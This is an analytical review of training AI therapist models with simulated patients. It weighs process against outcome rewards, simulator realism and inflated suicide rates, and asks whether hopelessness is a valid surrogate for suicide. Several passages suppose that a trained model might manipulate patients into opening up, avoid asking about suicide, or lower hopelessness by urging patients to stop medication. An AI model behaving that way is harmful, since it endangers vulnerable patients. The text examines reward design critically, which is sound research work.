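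It improved on nine dimensions, with its win rate on empathy rising from 31% to 82%, but got worse on crisis handling, ethics and giving suggestions. Chen and colleagues explain the declines by saying that general-purpose models tend to give direct advice and that training for counselling may reduce this tendency. They add that the model "remains effective for therapeutic purposes". That is hard to accept when the model has become worse at handling crises, since their script includes a client who is stockpiling pills. Their reward has no separate safety penalty, and crisis handling is only one of its 12 dimensions. As in TherapyGym without its penalty, training improved the model's counselling skills but not its safety.

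Comparing pairs makes the judging more reliable when the two models differ widely in quality. Two experienced counsellors agreed almost perfectly with the judge when a strong model was compared with a weak one. When both models were strong, their agreement with the judge fell to a kappa of about 0.57, although the counsellors still agreed with each other at 0.85. GRPO compares replies from the same model, which are likely to be close in quality, so training depends on the kind of comparison on which the judge is less reliable.

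### Process rewards against outcome rewards

The strongest argument for a process reward is that clinicians can check it. They can read a transcript to see whether the interviewer asked about medication, and overrule a judge model that got it wrong. This is how Schmidgall and colleagues found that their judge was too generous. But a clinician reading the same transcript could not verify that the patient's hopelessness would have been 2 the following week, only say whether it sounds plausible.

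A process reward also works with a less accurate simulator. The simulated patient has to provide a conversation in which good questions and some tact help, but its reaction isn't the score. If the patient is unrealistically talkative, as DeepMind's may have been, the model gets slightly wrong practice. With an outcome reward, the patient's reaction is the score, so any mistake in the simulator about what helps people becomes an error in the reward. DeepMind's finding that its simulator was good enough for training therefore does not apply to Steenstra and colleagues' proposal, whose simulator would have to be more accurate about what helps patients.

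Connor Bradley's mania has a cause, and the interviewer either finds it or does not. Much of the DeepMind reward measures this kind of success, and in an intake interview, good conduct and a good result are nearly the same thing. They can differ in therapy, where there is no hidden diagnosis to find. A therapist can set an agenda, ask for feedback and assign homework, and the patient may still go home feeling worse.

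Clinician performance and patient outcomes diverged in Steenstra and colleagues' audit, where the motivational interviewing prompt made ChatGPT assess risk more often but also led to more adverse outcomes. Which measure to believe depends on how much one trusts the simulator. TherapyGym's score hardly changed when a different simulator played the patient, presumably because it depends mostly on what the therapist writes. Such a score is robust but gives the trainer little information about the patient.

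Process rewards can also create bad incentives. Schmidgall and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for getting guarded patients to open up could learn to do so by manipulating them. A rubric would penalise this only if its author had anticipated it. An outcome reward might reflect the harm even if nobody had, but only if the simulated patient reacted to manipulation as a real one would.

A trainer could combine the two kinds of reward by giving credit for a fall in hopelessness only when the transcript passes a clinical checklist, including the questions about risk. Liu and colleagues similarly made their reward for short answers depend on the answer being correct. A therapist model that reduced hopelessness by announcing a cure would then get no credit. Clinicians could also read sessions where the two measures conflict, such as a technically excellent session after which the simulated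 patient relapsed, and decide whether the checklist or the simulator was wrong.

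## How closely simulated patients match real ones

Simulated patients can be judged on whether they sound like real patients, stick to their written profiles, change for the reasons real patients do, and come to harm about as often. A simulated patient that does well on one of these criteria may still do badly on the others. Training on outcomes depends mostly on the last two, because the reward comes from them, but most published evidence is about how the patients sound.

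### Sounding real

Steenstra and colleagues asked nine evaluators to read 30 first sessions from their simulator and rate the patients' realism. Six were professionals, three were graduate students, and all reported experience or knowledge of treating substance use disorders. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. The patients scored lowest on whether they could pass for real ones (3.47) and highest on whether their journal entries and adverse events made clinical sense (4.27). One evaluator said a simulated patient was just like a client of theirs of the same age. Another thought a patient sounded "like a dramatic Disney movie". Evaluators also noticed that some patients sounded hopeless even though their profiles put them in the "action" stage, which meant they were already working on their drinking.

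These ratings are encouraging but are weak evidence. Each evaluator read three or four transcripts, apparently without overlap, so it is unclear whether two evaluators would have agreed. They could see the patient's profile and logged reasoning, and they had no real transcripts for comparison. They also saw only first sessions and the week after, so nobody judged whether a patient's course over four weeks was believable. The high score for the journal entries means that individual weeks were plausible as stories, but an evaluator who read only three or four couldn't easily notice that too many of them end badly.

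Simulated patients can sound authentic and still be too easy to treat. For *CARE-Bench*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built 500 simulated clients from published Chinese counselling cases, and psychologists wrote an average of five rules for each, such as stubbornly arguing against suggestions at first. Two psychology professionals then talked with 50 of the clients and rated them out of 7. Clients given only a profile scored 5.85 for authenticity but 3.83 for challenging the counsellor. Adding the rules raised these scores to 6.25 and 4.08 but did not narrow the gap between them.

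### Keeping to the profile

Steenstra and colleagues also had the 15 simulated patients fill in standard clinical questionnaires and compared the answers with the patients' profiles. For hopelessness, the rank correlation between the assigned level and the questionnaire score was 0.97, where 1 would mean that both put the patients in exactly the same order. But the prompt had already told the model how hopeless each patient was, so the result shows only that the model can turn an assigned level into consistent answers. The patients filled in the questionnaires before any therapy, so the result doesn't show how their hopelessness responds to a therapist.

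Even when the prompt stated the level, some correlations were much lower, at 0.61 for negative core beliefs and 0.65 for preoccupation with drinking. For depression, the simulated patients were in roughly the right order (a correlation of 0.87) but often in the wrong severity category (a kappa of 0.33). A reward based on a fall from one level to another would require both the order and the levels to be correct.

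Simulated patients can also have a realistic total score but an unrealistic pattern of symptoms. Two real people with the same score on a depression questionnaire may have very different symptoms. One can't sleep or eat, while the other sleeps well but feels worthless. *The Average Patient* (2026) found that simulated patients from 17 language models varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents with the same total. On most questionnaires, they reported nearly every symptom at a middling level. They remained less varied than real people after changes to the prompt, with larger models and with extra reasoning, though giving the models real symptom profiles helped. A therapist model trained on such patients would see too little variety in symptoms, and could learn an approach that suits the average patient but few real ones.

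In *Eeyore*, Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025) trace part of the problem to how companies train general-purpose models. A model that has learned to be positive, supportive and safe has trouble talking like someone with severe depression, however careful the prompt. They instead trained a small model on 3,042 conversations between real people, from sources such as Reddit threads and counselling videos. The finished model sounded more authentic and kept closer to the profile than GPT-4o did with elaborate prompts.

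Partway through that training, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o check more than 4,000 of the model's replies. The average reply was consistent with 96.0% of the traits in the profile, but only 31.7% of replies were consistent with all of them. Most of the inconsistencies were subtle, and later training targeted them, but they matter more for training a therapist model than for teaching a student. If a simulated patient with severe symptoms talks for one reply as if the symptoms were mild, a program that estimates the patient's condition from the transcript could count that as an improvement.

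Persona drift, in which a simulated patient slides towards the underlying model's agreeable manner, is a slower version of this. Steenstra and colleagues want future work to separate drift from real progress, and they suggest looking at what changed. A patient can reasonably move from denying a drinking problem to working on it, but the aggression that comes with antisocial personality disorder should not vanish just because the conversation is long. Their audit shows no obvious sign of drift over four sessions. Recovery scores fell among patients who read the booklet and stayed flat under two of the chatbots, whereas drift towards agreeableness would probably have raised scores in every group. A longer simulation would also need a comparison group of patients who get no useful treatment.

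### Clients who are too easy to help

Real clients hold things back, change the subject and argue. *PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated clients tend to disclose too readily, accept the therapist's reinterpretation of their problems without resistance, and resolve their core issues in a single session. In one test conversation, a client simulated by Patient-Psi, which is built around CBT case formulations, had revealed the central conflict in her relationship by the fourth turn and was proposing her own solutions by the middle of the session.

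The PatientAct simulator makes disclosure depend on trust. The simulated client can discuss everyday symptoms from early on, but each painful memory has a trust threshold. Trust starts at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4. After each exchange, the model adjusts it up or down based on the therapist's message, by 0.25 for a slight effect or 0.5 for a significant one. If a memory of childhood rejection has a threshold of 3.5, the therapist needs at least two exchanges that raise trust significantly, or four that raise it slightly, before the client will talk about it. A therapist who asks too soon meets resistance, such as a one-word answer, a change of subject or open defensiveness. The client's responses also depend on attachment style, so an avoidant client builds trust slowly and reacts badly to pushing.

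Three raters with a background in psychology, who didn't know which simulator was which, scored each of 80 conversations. PatientAct got 3.82 out of 5 for the quality of its resistance, while the best of three older simulators got 3.15. When Sabour and colleagues put the client's whole profile into the prompt instead of releasing it gradually, the score fell to 2.78, apparently because a model tends to reveal information in its prompt that the client would keep secret. Steenstra and colleagues' simulator also works from a profile in the prompt, so it may have the same weakness.

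Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the year's other main attempt in *Beyond Compliance*. They trained a simulated client, ResistClient, to resist the counsellor, starting from 1,849 real counselling sessions in Chinese. Open collections of such sessions contain little resistance, partly because privacy rules and editing remove it. The researchers therefore had a language model find moments where the counsellor might have provoked the client and rewrite the next few turns to add resistance. They then trained a small model on the rewritten sessions, along with reasoning about why the client would resist.

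Both projects tested the same three older simulators, which allows a rough comparison. AnnaAgent changes the client's emotions during the conversation, and ConsistentMI tracks how receptive the client is to motivational interviewing.

| Simulator | Cooperative replies | Realism in the ResistClient study (0 to 3) | Realism in the PatientAct study (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-Psi | 87.9% | 1.87 | 3.52 |
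| AnnaAgent | 78.6% | 1.95 | 3.37 |
| ConsistentMI | 62.3% | 2.01 | 2.83 |
| ResistClient | 60.8% | 2.39 | Not tested |
| PatientAct | Not tested | Not tested | 4.15 |

Each team's raters preferred that team's own simulator, and the two groups ranked the three older simulators in opposite orders. In the ResistClient study, less cooperative simulators were rated more realistic, though the differences between the older three were small. In the PatientAct study, Patient-Psi was rated the most realistic of the three despite its compliance, and ConsistentMI was clearly the worst. The studies used different languages and therapist models, which may explain some of the disagreement. Still, the results suggest that realism ratings from a handful of experts are not stable, and that making a client less cooperative doesn't by itself make it more lifelike.

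Neither study reports how often real clients cooperate under the same conditions, so we can't tell whether 60.8% is too high, too low or about right. Another problem with the ResistClient study is that the same four counsellors checked the training labels and rated the results.

Models can also resist at the wrong moments. Liu and colleagues replayed the counsellors' side of 100 conversations and checked whether each simulator resisted where the rewritten client had. When the base model behind ResistClient was only instructed to resist, 36.5% of its resistance came at the right moments. Training raised this to 70.4%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.1 reached 59.3% with instructions alone. The rewriting model set the right moments and counsellors checked its labels, so these figures measure agreement with a theory of resistance more than agreement with real clients.

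Sabour and colleagues' results suggest that a judge model may not be able to pick the best simulator. They removed the steps in which PatientAct works out the client's reaction and chooses a behaviour. Human raters rated the simplified version worse on all five measures, while the judge model rated it better on all five. A developer relying on the judge would have removed steps that made the simulator more lifelike to people.

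A compliant simulated patient gives a poor reward signal because almost any encouragement seems to work. If hopelessness falls whenever the therapist says something warm and sensible, all eight rollouts in a GRPO group will look like successes, and chance differences in wording will determine which one the algorithm reinforces. Steenstra and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated patients may be easier for an AI therapist to persuade than real people are, even though some of the simulated ones were openly hostile.

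Excessive agreeableness could also make a simulated patient's condition worse. In the conversation about the torture machine, the patient came up with the metaphor, but readily accepted the chatbot's suggestion that the machine was inside their mind and drew a bleaker conclusion from it. A suggestible patient would make good therapists look more helpful than they are and bad ones more harmful.

### Changing for the right reasons

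*Feel the Difference?* (2025) is the most direct comparison of emotional change in real and generated therapy. It tracked each speaker's emotional tone through real CBT sessions and through sessions from CACTUS, a collection of conversations written by language models. The generated sessions were fluent and well organised, but emotions varied more in the real ones, where speakers also reacted to each other and regulated their feelings more authentically. Emotional arcs had little in common between speakers, and matched least between real and generated ones.

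This is a reason for caution about simulated change, but it doesn't establish how realistic Steenstra and colleagues' simulator is. The CACTUS conversations come from a simpler method without that simulator's hidden scores, and the real and generated sessions involved different clients and counsellors. The comparison also can't show why anyone's mood changed. Two sessions could have identical arcs even if one client felt better because of what the therapist said and the other because the session was about to end.

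A randomised study of medical advice offers a stricter test, because real and simulated people did the same task with the same chatbots. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to decide what care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name possible causes. Some could consult one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

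Bean and colleagues tested chatbots with human participants, then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants in 300 simulated conversations. The chatbots on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than the control group, while the simulated participants did so in 60.7%. The simulated participants also chose the right level of care more often, in 57.3% of cases compared with fewer than 44.2% for the people using chatbots.

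The simulated participants were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, each repeated ten times, they chose the right level of care either every time or never. Real people given the same scenario and chatbot disagreed with one another.

Simulated participants did unrealistically well on average, and their results also poorly predicted which scenarios real participants would find hard. For the level of care, the regression coefficients were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. A coefficient of 0.33 means that if simulated participants did 10 percentage points better on one scenario than another, real participants did only about 3 points better. For naming conditions, all three coefficients were close to zero or slightly negative. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per chatbot, but they are consistent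 with the DeepMind psychiatric trial, where gains in simulation barely predicted which cases would improve with real people.

The transcripts suggest why people did worse. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out important information. People also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but many people then left it out of their answer. A simulated participant is much less likely to fail in these ways because it has the whole case in its prompt and a language model's ability to pick out what matters.

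The participants were not ill, the chatbots date from 2024, and choosing between a doctor and an ambulance is very different from therapy. But therapy depends at least as much as that choice does on what people leave out and what they do with a suggestion afterwards. A simulated patient who understands a good coping strategy perfectly and remembers it all week would make the therapist model look effective when most of the work of therapy is still to be done.

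Using human actors doesn't easily solve this problem. Medical schools have long used them as standardised patients, but Steenstra and colleagues found no studies showing that such assessments can detect or predict harm from treatment. What a student says doesn't harm the actor. The main advantage of Steenstra and colleagues' approach is that it simulates the consequences of treatment, but this is also the part with the least evidence to support it.

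A better test would use real courses of therapy in which patients rated their hopelessness at every session. A researcher could give the simulator each patient's profile and the transcript of one session, have it predict the next rating, and compare the prediction with the patient's actual rating. If the simulator were no more accurate than assuming the rating stays the same, it would not be a sound basis for a reward. Steenstra and colleagues' validation does not include a test like this.

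The argument that a dangerous reply counts against a chatbot, however unrealistic the patient, works for testing because a clinician can see the danger without trusting the patient's reaction. Training also involves choosing between acceptable replies. If eight rollouts contain nothing alarming, GRPO still ranks them by reward, which depends only on how the simulated patient reacted, and makes the top ones more likely. If those reactions are unrealistic, GRPO can reinforce the wrong replies, even when the simulator is good at exposing bad chatbots.

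### Too many simulated deaths

Excluding the harmful agent, 13 of the audit's 150 simulated courses of treatment (8.7%) ended in suicide within four weeks. Real people with alcohol use disorder are also at high risk. *Suicide Risk in Alcohol Use Disorders* (Krystkiewicz and Soyka, 2025) reports that 40% attempt suicide at least once in their lives, so a simulator in which nobody came to harm would also be wrong. But deaths are much rarer than attempts. The review *Alcohol Use Disorders and Suicidal Behaviour* cites a 1986 finding that 2.2% of alcohol-dependent outpatients and 3.4% of inpatients die by suicide. It also cites a lifetime estimate of 18%.

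None of these figures covers four weeks, so the table gives the number of suicides to expect among 150 patients in four weeks if deaths are spread evenly over time.

| Basis | Suicides among 150 patients in four weeks |
|---|---|
| The simulator | 13 |
| 2.2% of outpatients, all within one year | 0.25 |
| 2.2% of outpatients, over ten years | 0.03 |
| 18% over a lifetime, taken as 30 years | 0.07 |

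The simulator's rate is about 50 times too high under the assumption most favourable to it, and about 200 to 500 times too high under the other two. The true gap is probably larger, because many simulated patients quit early and so were at risk for less than four weeks.

A simulator that inflates the suicide rate can still provide a useful reward. If it multiplied everyone's risk by the same amount, it would still rank conversations correctly from safest to most dangerous. It would also give the trainer more simulated deaths to learn from, which is useful when a realistic rate would produce almost none. But it would give suicide more weight relative to other outcomes. Suppose one style of therapy lowers hopelessness by a point more than another but raises the real risk of suicide that month from 0.02% to 0.04%. With a penalty of 100 points per suicide, the extra risk lowers the average reward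 by 0.02 points, and the style still scores well above the other. If the simulator makes every risk 200 times higher, the risk rises from 4% to 8%, which lowers the average reward by 4 points, and the model learns to avoid that style.

Some people would prefer the second result, because doubling the risk of suicide is a lot to accept for a one-point improvement in hopelessness, but the trainer should make that choice deliberately. If the multiplier were known and constant, the trainer could correct the penalty by dividing it by the multiplier.

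The simulator is unlikely to multiply every risk by the same factor. If the language model tends to end bleak stories with a death, it may add a similar risk to all of them, whatever the therapist did. Suppose two conversations have real risks of 0.01% and 0.1%, a tenfold difference. If the simulator adds 8 percentage points to both, the risks become 8.01% and 8.1%, and the second is only about 1% higher than the first. Telling the two apart reliably would take more than a million rollouts of each, compared with about 11,000 without the added deaths. Most of the therapist model's penalties would then be for deaths unrelated to what it said.

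The audit contains weak evidence of this. Four of the 13 simulated suicides were among patients who only read the official booklet on drinking, as many as under any of the chatbots, but the numbers are too small to be conclusive. Steenstra and colleagues calculated that 30 pairings per condition were enough for every measure to stabilise, but a stable estimate of a rare event can still be very imprecise. One death in 30 is compatible with a true rate of 0.1% to 17%, and four in 30 with a rate of 4% to 31%.

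Developers could at least use existing health records to correct the overall suicide rate among simulated patients. *Risk of suicide following an alcohol-related emergency hospital admission* (Bowden, John and colleagues, 2018) followed all 2.8 million residents of Wales aged 10 to 99 for up to six years, and separated admissions with and without another psychiatric condition. Developers could use data like these to estimate how often each type of simulated patient should die by suicide, but not how much a therapist's words should raise or lower that risk, because hospital records and death certificates don't record what therapists say.

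## Whether less hopelessness means fewer suicides

Even a perfect simulator could train a model towards the wrong goal. If a simulated patient's hopelessness rose and fell exactly as a real patient's would, rewarding a therapist model for lowering it would still save lives only if lowering hopelessness helps prevent suicide. Hopeless people die by suicide more often than others, but that correlation doesn't show that making them less hopeless would prevent their deaths.

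### How researchers measure hopelessness

Most studies use the Beck Hopelessness Scale, a questionnaire of 20 true-or-false statements that the psychiatrist Aaron Beck and colleagues published in 1974. *When digital engagement meets climate concern*, a 2026 study of adolescents, quotes one of them, "My future seems dark to me." Each answer that indicates hopelessness adds one point to the score. *The Effect of Depression and Hopelessness on Suicidal Risk in Young People* gives the usual bands: 0 to 3 is minimal, 4 to 8 mild, 9 to 14 moderate and 15 to 20 severe.

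The same score can mean different things in different groups. *Psychometric properties of the Beck Hopelessness Scale in Ecuadorian older adults* (Valdevila Figueira, Ramírez and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 2,233 older people living in the community, 40.1% of whom scored as moderately hopeless. Five of the scale's 20 statements worked so poorly in this group that the researchers dropped them from the main analysis. The other 15 gave consistent results.

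Nobody has established how a fall from 4 to 3 on the simulator's hopelessness score would translate to Beck's scale. Most of the evidence on hopelessness and suicide comes from people who filled in a questionnaire once, often years before the outcome.

### The theory behind the outcome table

Steenstra and colleagues link simulated suicide to hopelessness, perceived burdensomeness (feeling like a liability to others) and thwarted belongingness (feeling cut off from them). These three inner states are central to the interpersonal theory of suicide, which the psychologist Thomas Joiner set out in 2005.

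According to the theory, feeling like a burden or feeling cut off can each make someone passively wish to be dead. People actively desire suicide when they feel both and see no prospect of either changing. *Empirical extension of the interpersonal theory of suicide* calls this hopelessness about belonging and being a burden "interpersonal hopelessness" and distinguishes it from a generally bleak outlook, which is closer to what the simulator scores.

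Van Orden, Witte and colleagues (2010) argue in *The Interpersonal Theory of Suicide* that a person needs the capability to act on suicidal desire as well as the desire itself. The theory describes this capability as a reduced fear of death and a high tolerance for pain, built up through painful or frightening experiences. This would explain why most people who think about suicide never attempt it.

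None of the simulator's ten states tracks this capability. A patient's history may affect whether the language model simulates an attempt, but the scores don't separate patients who think about suicide from those likely to act. This is a particular weakness for patients with alcohol problems. Van Orden and colleagues cite research in which depression mainly predicted suicidal thoughts, while disorders involving agitation or poor impulse control, including substance use disorders, predicted which people with suicidal thoughts went on to attempt suicide.

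The theory has mixed support. *Interpersonal theory of suicide* (Forkmann, Glaesmer and colleagues, 2020) followed 308 patients admitted to German psychiatric hospitals after a suicide attempt or with severe suicidal thoughts. Of the 175 with complete information a year later, 43 had made an attempt since admission. The combination of burdensomeness, lack of belonging and capability did not predict these attempts. Burdensomeness alone did, and the odds of an attempt more than doubled with each standard deviation on the questionnaire. The loss of so many patients makes this a weak test of the full theory, but *The interpersonal theory of suicide* (Chu, Buchman-Schmitt and colleagues, 2017) reviewed a decade of research and also found only modest effects for the theory's combinations. Other combinations of the same factors predicted risk about as well.

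More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Mapping interpersonal-to-cognitive pathways with suicidal ideation* (2026) describes the evidence for thwarted belongingness as mixed and generally weaker than for burdensomeness. *Beyond diagnostic categories*, an October 2026 review of studies of university students, reports that a lack of belonging may be linked to suicidal thoughts through hopelessness, but does not treat this as a confirmed causal mechanism.

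### How well hopelessness predicts suicide

Researchers usually express the strength of a predictor as an odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio of 2 means the odds of the outcome are twice as high in people with the risk factor. *A direct comparison of theory-driven and machine learning prediction of suicide* (Schafer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) pooled results from 124 studies.

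| Basis for the prediction | Suicidal thoughts | Attempts | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness and depressive symptoms | 3.38 | 1.55 | 1.34 |
| All theories of suicide combined | 2.87 | 1.43 | 1.08 |
| Machine learning | 13.84 | 99.01 | 17.29 |

Hopelessness and depressive symptoms predicted suicidal thoughts fairly well but attempts much less well, and their association with deaths could be due to chance. This is a problem for the proposal, because it penalizes simulated deaths by suicide.

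Two other studies also found that hopelessness was more weakly linked to suicide attempts than to suicidal thoughts. *Clinical predictors of suicidal ideation, suicide attempts and suicide death*, a 2023 meta-analysis of people with depressive disorders, found that hopelessness predicted both but was more reliable for thoughts. It also cites another meta-analysis that found no significant relationship between hopelessness and suicidal behaviour. In *Predicting six month follow‐up of suicidal thoughts and attempts among youth* (2026), which covered 652 anxious young people seen in emergency departments, each extra point of hopelessness raised the odds of later suicidal thoughts by 3%. Hopelessness made no significant difference to the odds of an attempt once the researchers accounted for depression.

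Other risk factors predict about as poorly as hopelessness does. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017) pooled 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that no category of risk factor predicted much better than chance. Prediction had not improved over those 50 years.

Part of the difficulty is that suicide is rare even among people at high risk. At the usual cut-off of 9 points, Beck's scale flags about 80% of the people who later die by suicide, but also about 58% of those who do not. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 100 of whom will die by suicide, it would flag 80 of the 100 and 5,742 of the other 9,900. Only about 1 in 73 of the flagged patients would die by suicide, compared with 1 in 100 of the whole group.

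A trainer could instead use a risk estimate from one of the machine-learning models in the table, which combine many facts about a person, as the reward. The figures for these models look better than they should because Schafer and colleagues accepted machine-learning studies that measured the predictors and the outcome at the same time, but required studies of theories to predict later events. Even a very accurate risk estimate could be a poor reward, because it may depend on facts that therapy can't change, such as a previous suicide attempt, which is one of the best predictors of another.

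### Predictors and surrogate outcomes

A surrogate outcome is a measure used in place of the outcome that matters, usually because that outcome is rare or takes years to appear. In the proposed reward, hopelessness would be the surrogate for suicide. A surrogate works only if a treatment that improves it thereby improves the real outcome, so it isn't enough for hopelessness to predict suicide. Hopelessness might cause suicide, or it might accompany something else that does, such as depression or unbearable emotional pain. Franklin and Ribeiro, who worked on the 50-year review, raise the question of cause separately from that of prediction.

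*Psychological pain and suicidal behavior* describes a study of 611 students in which changes in hopelessness predicted changes in suicidal thoughts over four months. But changes in psychological pain also predicted them, and in another study the paper reviews, hopelessness no longer predicted suicidal thoughts once the researchers accounted for this pain.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate. In plain words, they are:

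1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the real outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the real outcome.
4. Once you know a patient's result on the surrogate, knowing which treatment they had tells you nothing more about their real outcome.

The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet, because it requires the treatment's whole effect to pass through the surrogate. If a therapist persuades a patient to let a relative remove something dangerous from the house, the patient is safer even if their hopelessness hasn't changed, so the criterion is not met.

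The criteria must also be met separately for each treatment. Even if hopelessness proved a good surrogate in trials of cognitive therapy delivered by human therapists, it might not be one for a trained chatbot, which might lower hopelessness by other means.

A treatment can suppress a predictor of death and still cause more deaths. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s gave them drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo, and enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, because the drugs also had other effects on the heart that killed people.

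A therapist model could do similar damage if it relieved hopelessness by persuading a patient to stop medication, or by becoming the only one the patient confides in. The patient might report feeling better for weeks.

### What is known to prevent suicidal behaviour

If lowering hopelessness were the main way to prevent suicide, the treatments that best prevent suicide should usually lower hopelessness. The evidence is patchy, because trials rarely have enough patients to study deaths and many don't test how a treatment works. As of 2010, Van Orden and colleagues counted only two interventions shown to prevent deaths by suicide, and only one psychotherapy shown in more than one trial to prevent attempts.

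Both of those interventions involved keeping in touch with people. In one, Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom sent short, caring letters to people who had declined further treatment after a psychiatric hospital stay. Fewer of them died by suicide than in a group who got no letters, and the difference was significant over the first two years. The other was a trial with 1,867 people in five countries who had attempted suicide. Some received an hour of information and then regular calls or visits. Eighteen months later, 0.2% of this group had died by suicide, compared with 2.2% of those who had the usual care. Later trials of similar contact have had mixed results. The letters may have made people feel less alone, as the interpersonal theory suggests, but neither trial showed that contact worked by reducing hopelessness.

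Safety planning prepares a patient for the next crisis. Nobile, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026), in *Use of a Conversational Agent for Training Mental Health Professionals*, describe six steps:

1. Recognise the signs that a crisis is beginning.
2. List things the patient can do alone to cope.
3. List people and places that offer distraction.
4. List people who can help.
5. List professional and emergency contacts.
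6. Make the home safer by reducing access to lethal means.

Nobile and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 3,536 patients by Chani Nuij and colleagues (2021). Patients who received safety planning had a 43% lower risk of suicidal behaviour, but the analysis found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts. A plan may give some patients hope, but most of its steps are for patients to take while they feel hopeless, so there's little reason to think that lower hopelessness explains the whole benefit.

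Limiting access to lethal means can also reduce suicides without therapy and without making people more hopeful beforehand. Suicides fell in several countries after they made a common means harder to obtain or less deadly. Many suicidal crises are short, and someone who gets through one because nothing dangerous was at hand may never attempt suicide again.

The best evidence on hopelessness itself comes from psychotherapy, and it is mixed. The therapy that Van Orden and colleagues counted was dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to tolerate distress and manage strong emotions. In its first trial (Linehan and colleagues, 1991), women who received it harmed themselves less often than women who received usual care, but hopelessness fell by about the same amount in both groups. A reward based on hopelessness would therefore have given the two treatments about the same score.

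Cognitive therapy for people who had recently attempted suicide is a better case for the proposal. In a 2005 trial by Gregory Brown and colleagues, 24% of the patients who received it made another attempt within 18 months, compared with 42% of those in usual care. The therapy group was also less hopeless at six months. Lower hopelessness may have helped prevent attempts, but the therapy also taught patients how to cope with a crisis, and the two effects can't be separated in this trial.

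### What a reward for hopelessness would miss

A hypothetical example shows how the reward could favour the less safe of two policies. Each policy treats 1,000 simulated patients who all start with a hopelessness score of 4. The first concentrates on comfort, and the scores of 700 patients fall to 2. The second spends part of its time on safety planning, and the scores of only 500 patients fall to 2. Everyone else stays at 4. Under the first policy, 2% of patients with a final score of 2 and 4% of those with a final score of 4 later attempt suicide. Safety planning halves both rates, so 15 patients attempt suicide under the second policy, compared with 26 under the first.

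| Policy | Average fall in hopelessness | Simulated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 1.4 | 26 |
| Comfort and safety planning | 1.0 | 15 |

A reward based only on hopelessness is higher for the first policy, even though that policy leads to 11 more simulated attempts than the second. Hopelessness predicts attempts under both policies, so Prentice's third criterion holds, but the fourth does not.

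A penalty of more than about 36 points for each simulated attempt would give the second policy the higher score. But the penalty helps only if the simulator reproduces the benefit of safety planning. If the language model's simulated suicide attempts depend mostly on hopelessness, the second policy will appear to cause more attempts, and a larger penalty will make the training error worse.

The audit's standard for crises has four steps: the therapist should ask directly whether the patient is thinking about suicide, try to calm the situation, recommend emergency services, and alert a human supervisor if there is one. These steps include little attempt to improve the patient's mood. A reward based only on reducing hopelessness gives no credit for asking about suicide unless the patient happens to feel better after being asked. Research has generally found that asking people about suicide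 does not give them the idea, but many people believe it does, and a language model could reproduce that belief from its training text. If the simulated patient became more hopeless after being asked, the therapist model would learn to avoid the question.

Handing over to a human has another disadvantage under this reward. The benefit comes from what the human does next, but the simulator includes only a therapist and a patient. Unless the language model that writes the patient's following week includes a human who helps, the handover only ends a conversation in which the therapist model could have lowered the hopelessness score further. A trainer would need to reward handovers directly, with a process reward, or simulate the help that follows.

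### What counts as a prevented suicide

Steenstra and colleagues also suggest rewarding the model for preventing a suicide, which avoids relying on hopelessness as a surrogate. But nobody can tell from one conversation whether it prevented a suicide, because nobody can observe whether the patient would have died if the conversation had gone differently. If a patient talks to a therapist model and is alive a week later, the model may have saved them, or they might have survived anyway.

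Clinical trials avoid this problem by comparing groups. In the five-country trial, the difference between 2.2% and 0.2% suggests that follow-up contact prevented about two deaths for every 100 people, although it doesn't show whose deaths were prevented.

A simulator can rerun the same patient from the same starting point with a different policy, but one run of each policy can't show whether a suicide was prevented, because the outcome is partly random. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of simulated suicide under either of two identical policies. If the trainer runs each policy once, there is a 9% chance that the patient dies under the first and survives under the second. Counting that as a prevented suicide would reward the second policy even though it is no better. The trainer has to subtract the equally common cases in which the patient survives under the first policy and dies under the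 second, which means estimating the difference in risk from many runs.

If the second policy halves the risk from 10% to 5%, the patient dies only with the first policy in 9.5% of paired runs and only with the second in 4.5%. The difference equals the true benefit of 5 percentage points, but in about a third of the pairs with different outcomes, the patient survives only with the worse policy.

Some of this noise comes from events that have nothing to do with the therapist. The language model writes each week from scratch, so a patient might lose their job in one run and keep it in the other. A trainer could write such events in advance and use them in both runs, which would bring the comparison closer to showing what another therapist would have changed in the same life. The trainer would still have to decide which events the therapist could have influenced. A quarrel at home, for example,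 could be bad luck or a result of the therapist's advice.

More runs and fixed events would make the answer more precise but not necessarily more accurate. Steenstra and colleagues describe the simulated outcomes as "causally linked" to changes in the inner states, although they label those states "predictive constructs" in their list of outcomes. Most of the research supports only the claim that these states predict the outcomes. If the simulator assumes that hopelessness leads to suicide, a policy that lowers hopelessness will prevent simulated suicides whether or not the assumption is true, so the result isn't evidence for it.

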